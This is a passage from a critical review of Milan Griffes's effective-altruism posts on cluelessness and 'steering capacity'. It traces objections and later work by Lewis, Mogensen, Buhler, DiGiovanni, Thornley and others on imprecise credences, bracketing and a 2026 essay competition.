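To improve foresight, he suggests Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which studied how to make better forecasts, along with prediction markets such as PredictIt and the polling aggregator 538. He also lists reducing existential risk, which in the analogy means avoiding large obstacles, including "lock-in", where civilisation gets permanently stuck in a poor state. On this, he points to a yearly review of AI safety work and to Open Philanthropy's material on other risks.

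Lastly, he wants more people who are both well-intentioned and highly capable. He mentions CFAR, which teaches reasoning skills, and SPARC, a summer programme for talented students. He adds that psychedelic experiences might improve the intentions of capable people who haven't thought much about what matters.

Griffes isn't sure how to rank the five. His top two would probably be understanding what matters and predictive power, but he says he holds this view very weakly. He is also open to causes that EA hadn't looked at closely, such as education.

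Griffes lists global health and animal welfare under the heading "deprioritize, maybe". He thinks supporters of this work need to show that it affects steering capacity. He doesn't deny that bednets save lives or that farm campaigns reduce suffering, but he thinks these benefits alone are "not competitive under this framework".

For animal welfare, the most promising effect is on people's values, because, Griffes argues, the animals themselves cannot help "steer the ship". If a campaign leads more people to take animals' interests seriously, it may improve civilisation's intent. A supporter would have to show that the change in attitudes lasts after the campaign ends, and that campaigning compares well with other ways of improving our values. The number of hens freed from cages wouldn't show either.

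This reason doesn't apply to global health. A child who survives malaria may grow up to be a scientist or a good official, so bednets could add to the supply of capable people. Griffes doesn't discuss this. He says health programmes might regain their place by improving coordination, or by making societies more stable and so reducing existential risk. A supporter of these programmes would have to show, for example, that countries with less malaria become more peaceful or cooperate better, and that this effect is large compared with what the same money would achieve in the favoured areas.

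That is a demanding test. In *What consequences?*, Griffes argued that we couldn't tell whether bednets would make Uganda more or less stable. If he is right, nobody can pass the test at present. His five favoured causes should have to pass it too, but for most of them he gives only a short argument that they would help.

### Are these the right attributes?

Commenters on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, had trouble telling wisdom from predictive power. Griffes replied on both sites that predictive power is the ability to see what is coming, and wisdom is the ability to judge whether it is good or bad by one's own values. The distinction is useful because two people might agree that a technology will arrive in ten years but disagree about whether to welcome it, and better forecasting alone wouldn't resolve that.

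The Forum commenter also thought that intent overlaps with wisdom and affects coordination, since people with very different aims find it harder to agree. Griffes agreed that the attributes were all intertwined, and didn't think there was a useful way to separate them cleanly.

The same commenter called the post the best of the series but doubted that it was very original, because Bostrom already had a model with three factors (technology, insight and coordination) and Griffes seemed to have added only intent. Someone in the thread then quoted a 2013 passage in which Bostrom also lists uncorrupted values, so intent wasn't new either. In that passage, Bostrom's first factor covers both predicting outcomes and understanding what they would mean for human values. Griffes's five attributes are therefore close to Bostrom's four with the first split in two.

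Griffes does add a way to sort existing causes, but the commenter also pointed out that he doesn't use his five attributes to explain his five priorities. Intent clearly covers finding out what matters, and predictive power covers forecasting, but existential risk doesn't obviously fit any attribute, and none of the priorities is mainly about capability. Griffes called this a good point and promised to think about it more.

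Another commenter proposed "sensitivity" as a further attribute. Of two ships equally good at prediction, one with cameras and long-range sensors will do much better than a blind one. For EA, this would mean basic research into the current state of the world.

### How the attributes combine

The Forum commenter's most useful question was how the attributes interact. The commenter asked whether we should multiply them, whether some combinations are better than others, or whether some attributes should grow faster than others. Griffes replied to other parts of the comment but not to this question.

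The commenter suggested that every attribute might have to reach a certain level for the whole project to succeed. A simple way to picture this is to score each attribute from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores. Suppose four attributes stand at 0.9 and the fifth at 0.2:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.13.

Raising the weakest attribute from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the result to about 0.26. Raising one of the others from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0 adds only 11%. If we added the scores instead, an extra 0.1 would raise the total by the same amount whichever attribute it went to.

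The commenter thought that this kind of multiplicative dependence could support a portfolio. It does if we don't know which attribute is weakest, or if several are about equally weak, but if we know that one is clearly weakest, it is a reason to concentrate on that one.

Multiplying the attributes also implies that more of any attribute is always better, which Bostrom's model doesn't. The commenter sees an advantage in that model because it allows for "differential progress", in which wisdom should grow faster than coordination, and coordination faster than technological capacity. We can see why the order matters by letting intent be negative, to represent people who want something harmful. If intent is −0.2 and the other attributes are 0.9, the product is about −0.13, and raising capability to 1.0 makes it worse, at about −0.15. Griffes names capability as something to improve without discussing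 this danger.

### Does cluelessness support a portfolio?

Griffes compares his portfolio to "hits-based giving", Open Philanthropy's policy of funding many promising projects in the expectation that most will fail. The Forum commenter objected that hits-based giving only means being roughly neutral about risk, which doesn't imply a portfolio. A risk-neutral donor could put everything into one long shot if it had the highest expected value. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy spread its grants for other reasons, such as keeping its options open and taking several moral worldviews seriously. Griffes's reply didn't address this point either.

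The objection seems correct. Having many projects also makes the overall result less dependent on luck, but we still don't know whether the projects are good. Suppose the expected value of each of ten projects may be anything from −1 to +1.2, and our doubts about them are unrelated. Their combined expected value may then be anything from −10 to +12. A portfolio helps if we can watch the projects, stop the bad ones and expand the good ones. That works for failures that show up within a few years, but Griffes mainly worries about consequences more than 30 years away.

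### When to act directly

Another commenter valued steering capacity but wanted a balance between building it and acting on problems directly. They argued that many direct actions are urgent, that waiting makes sense only if we can use the time to become less clueless, and that acting can be the best way to learn. They agreed with Griffes that things become clearer as they get closer, and accepted that direct actions can be bad if they close off later options. No reply from Griffes appears.

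Griffes could accept the point about urgency without changing his ranking. A wiser civilisation later cannot help a child who dies of malaria this year, but on his premise the far future may still matter more. The point about learning is harder to dismiss because it concerns steering capacity itself. A charity that distributes nets learns whether families use them and how local suppliers and officials respond. Griffes said careful investigation could give us this kind of knowledge about indirect effects.

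### Do we need clues to get clues?

The deepest objection came from a commenter who applied the ethical precautionary principle to Griffes's own advice. Our best analysis may suggest that a project will make future people wiser. But if we must always act as if a crucial consideration remained undiscovered, we should also worry that it would show the project has no effect or makes them less wise. The commenter asked whether we must already have some clues before we can "bootstrap our way into more cluefulness". This comment also has no visible reply.

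Reasons for and against Griffes's priorities are easy to find. More efficient governance helps a government with bad aims as well as one with good aims. A better forecast about stratospheric aerosols might lead countries to negotiate or start a race. Free information can't lower the expected value of a decision for one person who decides alone and uses it rationally. But Griffes wants to improve the abilities of everyone who shapes the future, and those people may use those abilities against each other.

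Griffes might answer that improving steering capacity takes less knowledge than judging the long-run effect of bednets. We needn't predict what problems people will face, only that people who have more foresight and cooperate better will usually handle them better. This argument is plausible, and it may well be enough for someone willing to act on a best guess, but the precautionary principle was supposed to make us distrust plausible arguments of this kind. If Griffes relaxes the principle for steering capacity, he has to explain why supporters of global health can't relax it too. Buhler's (2025) *Quick takeaways from Griffes’ Doing good while clueless* later extended the doubt to all five attributes.

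Other readers were more easily persuaded, including Evelyn Ciara, who reviewed the post for a Forum contest on the best writing from EA's first decade. The contest took reviews from 15 December 2021 to 15 January 2022. Ciara said the post had clarified which causes to prioritise under longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and called it one of the few systematic attempts to do this. In May, Lizka (2022) announced in *Results from the First Decade Review* that Ciara's review had won a $100 prize, though Griffes's post wasn't among the 14 winning posts.

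Ciara was glad to see progress in the areas Griffes had named, such as the founding in 2020 of the Effective Institutions Project, which works on how institutions make decisions. Ciara also goes further than Griffes did, saying that we can "reliably do good over the long term" despite our cluelessness, but doesn't answer the bootstrapping objection to this claim. Economic growth, one of Ciara's proposed additions to the list, illustrates the difficulty. It might increase steering capacity by giving us more resources to avoid risks, but Greaves had included the effect of wealth on extinction risk among the reasons we are clueless about bednets.

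## 2018 to 2026: how the posts fared as the debate moved on

### What Griffes did with the idea

In "Doing good while clueless", Griffes mentioned in passing that psychedelic experiences might improve people's intentions. Fifteen months later, in *Cash prizes for the best arguments against psychedelics being an EA cause*, Griffes (2019) offered $400, $200 and $100 for the three most upvoted arguments against adopting psychedelic research and advocacy as a cause.

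Griffes's own argument for psychedelics as a cause relies on cluelessness. He says that because we can't foresee the long-term results of what we do, anyone setting priorities for the far future should give a lot of weight to "robustness to cluelessness". Increasing the number of well-intentioned, capable people seems robust to him because they can correct mistakes along the way. Psychedelics might help by reducing negative self-talk and changing how people think about the self and its interests.

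His other example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's work to make researchers aware of the AI alignment problem, which he thinks does good "in almost every scenario you can imagine". He concedes in a footnote that there are exceptions and suggests treating robustness as a matter of degree. This standard is much looser and more usable than his precautionary principle, which was about considerations nobody has imagined yet. But he doesn't explain why publicity about AI alignment is robust when publicity about stratospheric aerosols was his example of something that could go either way.

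In a highly upvoted reply, Gregory Lewis agreed that a way of making people more capable would matter for the long term, but thought the evidence that psychedelics do this was even weaker than the evidence that they treat mental illness. Lewis considered the case for psychedelics about as good as the case for CFAR's training in reasoning, and would have turned down both. Lewis disputed whether psychedelics work, but didn't question whether more capable people would make the far future better.

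In *Milan Griffes on EA blindspots*, Leech (2022) wrote that Griffes "takes cluelessness unusually seriously", and guessed that this was one reason he had left GiveWell. Leech also reproduced Griffes's list of points that he thought EA was failing to hear. One was that cluelessness is a severe challenge to longtermism, which sounds more pessimistic than Griffes's 2018 post.

In a later comment, collected in *All of Milan Griffes's Comments + Replies*, Griffes wrote that the positive knock-on effects of extra funding for animal welfare are "likely far greater" than those of extra funding for global health. Someone asked which effects he had in mind, and no answer appears. In 2018 he had given both causes lower priority until their supporters could show that work on them improved steering capacity, but he offered no such evidence in the comment for ranking animal welfare above global health.

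### If no single number is justified

In "Just take the expected value", Griffes doubted that we can get from several plausible estimates to one. Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020) examines what follows if we can't. Mogensen uses Greaves's liberal rule but calls it the maximality rule. It forbids an option only if another does better on every probability function in the representor. Mogensen finds the rule plausible, but argues that it conflicts with many of EA's priority rankings.

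The main example is a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, put invented numbers on it. Saving a child from malaria is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. Future generations get −100 if the world runs out of resources and +50 if it doesn't. If the donor gives to Make-A-Wish, the probability of running out is 0.3, so the expected value is

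1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6.

Bednets may affect the size of the population, so if the donor gives to nets the probability p is imprecise. Let it be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. (Kollin and colleagues start at 0.3, but then the nets could never be better for future people, and they want that comparison to be open.) The expected value of the nets is

10 − 100p + 50(1 − p) = 60 − 150p,

which runs from +30 down to −60. The nets do better than the wish if p is below 0.36 and worse if it is above. Neither option wins on every function, so maximality permits both, although one saves a life and the other grants a wish.

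Mogensen thinks the problem also applies to work on existential risk, because we have no good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims and won't get any soon. In the Forum discussion of the paper, one user suggested saving the money until better evidence turned up. Another asked why, if we are clueless, we should expect giving future decision-makers more power to be good. This question is close to the bootstrapping objection to Griffes.

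### Precise but fragile credences

Lewis responded to both Greaves and Mogensen, and thinks imprecise credences are the wrong way to describe deep uncertainty. One complaint is that under rules like maximality, a single function can block a recommendation. In the example, if p ranges from 0.2 to 0.35, the nets do better on every function. If the range extends to 0.37, they do worse on a few functions and the rule no longer recommends them, even though most of the range still favours them. Lewis thinks we usually have some idea which functions are more reasonable, and should use it.

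Lewis also worries that evidence may never narrow the range of an imprecise credence. Suppose we know nothing about a coin's bias, so our representor includes every probability of heads between 0 and 1. However many times we toss the coin, the set will still contain functions that give almost every probability of heads, because some were so resistant to evidence at the start that the tosses barely changed them. A defender of imprecise credences can leave out the functions most resistant to evidence, but needs a reason for drawing the line in a particular place.

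Lewis's positive argument comes from forecasting. In December 2017, without studying the politics of the 27 countries, Lewis gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro within about a year, and none did. One success proves little, but Lewis's forecasts on many unfamiliar subjects did much better than chance, and so did the median forecaster's. Lewis infers that rough guesses about long-run effects are probably also better than nothing.

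On this view, the donor in the example should settle on a best guess, say p = 0.34, and give to the nets. But a little more thought might move the guess to 0.38, which would favour Make-A-Wish, so research into population and resources could be worth more than another study of how well nets work. This gives Griffes a reason to value foresight without rejecting expected value.

It also partly answers his suspicion of estimates that don't come from a clear model, since forecasters' quick guesses often don't come from one either. It is weakest in the step from politics to the far future, where nobody has the track record that Clifton asked for in a comment on Griffes's post in 2017.

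### Buhler on the missing map

Jim Buhler directly criticises steering capacity in a post written in August 2024 and published a year later. In Griffes's analogy, the travellers have an incomplete map. Buhler asks why we should assume the map is merely incomplete. Perhaps, he suggests, there is no map, and it is hardly possible to make one beyond a certain point.

If so, Buhler argues, we have no reason to think that the five attributes are good. We can't predict where the ship is going, so we can't say that having well-intentioned people on board helps. Some crucial consideration that we have neglected or never thought of might mean that the attributes make things worse. Griffes needs to show that this is less plausible than the opposite, and Buhler thinks he only assumes it.

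Griffes replied in September 2025 and asked which alternatives Buhler preferred. Buhler answered that longtermists hadn't identified any that escape the problem. Buhler thought most people would probably choose making sure the ship isn't destroyed, but had seen no convincing argument that even this is good in the long run. Buhler also found research to become less clueless tempting, but said that better predictive power might turn out to be bad too.

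Griffes then asked how Buhler decided what to work on. Buhler gave two aims. The first is to find another guide to action for when standard consequentialism gives no answer. The second is to reduce animal suffering in the short term, or to find reliable ways of doing so, because Buhler suspects that most plausible guides would favor it. Cluelessness affects the second aim too, since it can be hard to tell how fishing affects animals overall, even if we ignore the distant future.

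Griffes's questions are reasonable to ask a critic, but they don't support the five attributes. If every option is equally unsupported, steering capacity isn't good just because nothing better is available. Buhler's position does have a practical drawback, though, since someone who accepts it has to look outside standard consequentialism for a reason to do anything.

Griffes hopes that later people will know things we can't, but this doesn't answer the objection either, because Buhler doubts that we can expect them to use that knowledge well.

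In November 2025, Buhler's *A list of resources on Cluelessness* put "Doing good while clueless" and Lewis's essay among the attempts to debunk the reasons for cluelessness, and "Just take the expected value" under indeterminate beliefs. The classification is fair, and it brings out a tension in the series. Griffes starts by arguing that we are clueless about most attempts to do good, and ends with a list of what he thinks are exceptions.

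### The unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni made a more general argument for cluelessness in a 2025 sequence of posts. It is based on unawareness, meaning that we haven't thought of many possible consequences and have only a rough idea of others. "Humanity settles other star systems", for example, covers futures that differ enormously in value.

*Cluelessness: Summary of the argument* (DiGiovanni 2026) restates the argument in three premises. The first, which is normative, is that to prefer one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough for the action to seem good by some rule of thumb.

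The second premise, which is conceptual, is that if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no argument for expecting this idealised self to rank the first action above the second, below it or level with it. DiGiovanni applies this to both informal best guesses and exact figures. The third premise, which is empirical, is that our understanding is that coarse for any pair of actions. It follows that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another.

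DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. Compassion and rules against dishonesty can still guide us, because they don't depend on the total consequences.

Greaves had worried that her conditions for complex cluelessness also fit everyday choices, such as what to study at university. DiGiovanni answers a similar objection by saying that cluelessness is a matter of degree. On this view, in everyday life we have a fair understanding of how our actions work and a record of success in similar situations. We have neither when we try to improve the whole future, and effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier views.

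He gives Lewis a related answer, arguing that success at near-term forecasting is weak evidence that our guesses about the far future are better than chance. We have to weigh it against the likelihood that the possibilities we think of are a biased sample, and he sees no principled way to do that. This is a good reply to the claim that forecasting settles the matter, but it doesn't show that Lewis's best guess is worse than suspending judgement.

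DiGiovanni also considers whether we could avoid the problem by building capacity, so that wiser and better-resourced successors can act for us. He takes this idea from Bostrom and others, but it is very close to Griffes's steering capacity. He divides capacity-building into two kinds.

Ambitious projects, such as building a movement or making civilisation wiser, have large side effects. To increase the influence of good values in the far future, we would have to push many poorly understood mechanisms in the right direction. Drawing attention to a problem can also make it worse.

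DiGiovanni argues that even modest, safer-looking projects, such as saving money or doing research that we share selectively, could have bad side effects. He accepts that they might help our successors do a lot of good. But other people might copy the saver and miss an urgent opportunity, and research might draw our attention to a project that turns out worse than what we would have done otherwise. He admits that raising these side effects may sound like nitpicking, but says we find them easy to dismiss only because we give too much weight to the consequences we intend.

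This is the hardest part of his argument to accept. Saving money obviously gives our successors more options, while the harms he describes take longer to explain. But if both the benefits and the harms could include very large effects on the far future, he only has to show that we can't tell which are greater, not that the harms probably outweigh the benefits. Griffes would have to argue that the benefits are clearly more probable or larger, and his 2018 post doesn't try to.

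### Setting aside what we are clueless about

Kollin and Clifton, with DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé, propose a different way to choose, called bracketing. We set aside the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. In the donation example, we can't say which option is better for future generations, so we leave those effects out. We then compare a child's life, worth 10, with a wish, worth 1, so the donor should give to the nets.

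Bracketing has two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, we consider each affected person separately, leave out everyone for whom we can't tell which option is better, and add up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, we look for the largest groups for which we can tell which option is better in total. The two versions can disagree. The table shows an invented case, giving option A's advantage over option B for three people in two possible situations, when we have no idea how likely each situation is.

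| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | +10 | −8 |
| Cat | −8 | +10 |
| Total | +1 | +1 |

We can't tell which option is better for Ben or for Cat, so the bottom-up version counts only Ann and chooses B. The top-down version chooses A, because A is better in total whatever happens. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason. Impartial Partially (2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, defends the bottom-up version by arguing that our reasons to help come from individual people. In this case only Ann has a definite complaint, and it is against A.

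Either version could reverse Griffes's ranking. He demoted global health because its known benefits go to people alive now, and bracketing may favour it for the same reason. Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing supports near-term work in general. They don't think we can get around the problem by targeting an event with predictable long-run effects, such as human extinction, because our attempts to prevent it may backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals, for example, might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Greaves and William MacAskill have taken the opposite view, that no plausible degree of imprecision would undermine the case for longtermism.

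Bracketing has problems of its own. It can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, though the authors argue that this needn't lead to a series of bad choices. It may also give no answer. Clifton imagines a campaign that gets people to eat less meat. The campaign spares farmed animals, but if farms had replaced wild habitat, it may also lead to more wild animals with bad lives. If we can't compare the two effects, one acceptable way of grouping the animals favours the campaign and another counts against it.

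Even the bednets may not be a clear case outside the simplified example. DiGiovanni points out that a donation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. If we have to count those people separately, we are again clueless about whether the good outweighs the bad.

### The 2026 competition

In June 2026 the EA Forum invited essays against DiGiovanni's argument. Tremlett (2026), in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, said that the argument would have severe implications for EA if it was right, but that it had received little public response and no definitive critique. The Forum published selected entries during *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), from 17 to 23 August.

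Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported in *Results* that the competition received 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, gave the first prize of $2,500 to Elliott Thornley, and Magnus Vinding and Impartial Partially shared second place. The judges did not award a further prize of up to $50,000, and said the essays had not significantly changed their minds. All three had already published work on the side the essays attacked, so their response is only weak evidence that the essays failed.

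Thornley argues that imprecise credences can still justify some preferences. As an invented example, suppose that at one end of our range of probabilities project A has an expected value of +10 and project B −10, and at the other end the values are reversed. Project C is worth −1 throughout. Neither A nor B beats C across the whole range, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, because its expected value is always 0. We can therefore prefer the coin toss to C on impartial grounds, which contradicts DiGiovanni's conclusion. Thornley suggests ruling out options like C, which aren't best anywhere in the range, and choosing one that is uniquely best somewhere in it.

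Clifton called this "a really neat argument" but wasn't sure that we can identify such options in practice, or that we have to prefer the coin toss. He also thinks that being best on one function is very weak support, since the same option may look terrible on another. In the example, A is permissible although it may be worth −10. The argument seems to show that DiGiovanni's conclusion is too sweeping, at least in principle, but it gives us little guidance on choosing between A and B.

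Vinding objects to maximality for a reason similar to Lewis's, that a single function that ranks the options differently can turn a clear verdict into no verdict. He proposes degrees of preference instead. One of his measures takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges of expected value and divides it by half the ranges' combined width. In the donation example with p between 0.2 and 0.35, the nets score +1.13 against Make-A-Wish. If the upper limit of p rises to 0.37, their score falls only to +0.88, while maximality goes from requiring the nets to permitting either option.

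With the full range of 0.2 to 0.8, the score is −0.47, which favours Make-A-Wish. With a range of 0 to 0.7, it is about +0.03. Clifton's main worry is that the edges of our representors are "hopelessly fuzzy". This matters because the measure's recommendation may depend on where we happened to draw them.

Vinding thinks that research to refine our estimates and building up flexible resources may do well on such a measure. Griffes recommended something similar in 2018, and Vinding's suggestion raises the same question of whether more knowledge and resources will lead to better results. Vinding's approach makes this easier to answer, because he needs only a balance in their favour, not agreement across the whole representor.

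On 1 September, DiGiovanni responded to several of the essays. He said that many had offered reasons for an action, such as donating to an effective charity, but that he was claiming the balance of reasons doesn't favour any action. He thinks we have positive grounds to expect weighty considerations on both sides, including within the broad outcomes we can already imagine, so he denied that his argument rests on the mere possibility of unknown harms. The same reply applies to steering capacity. He can agree with Griffes that wisdom and foresight often help people and still ask why those benefits should outweigh the effects we understand only in outline.
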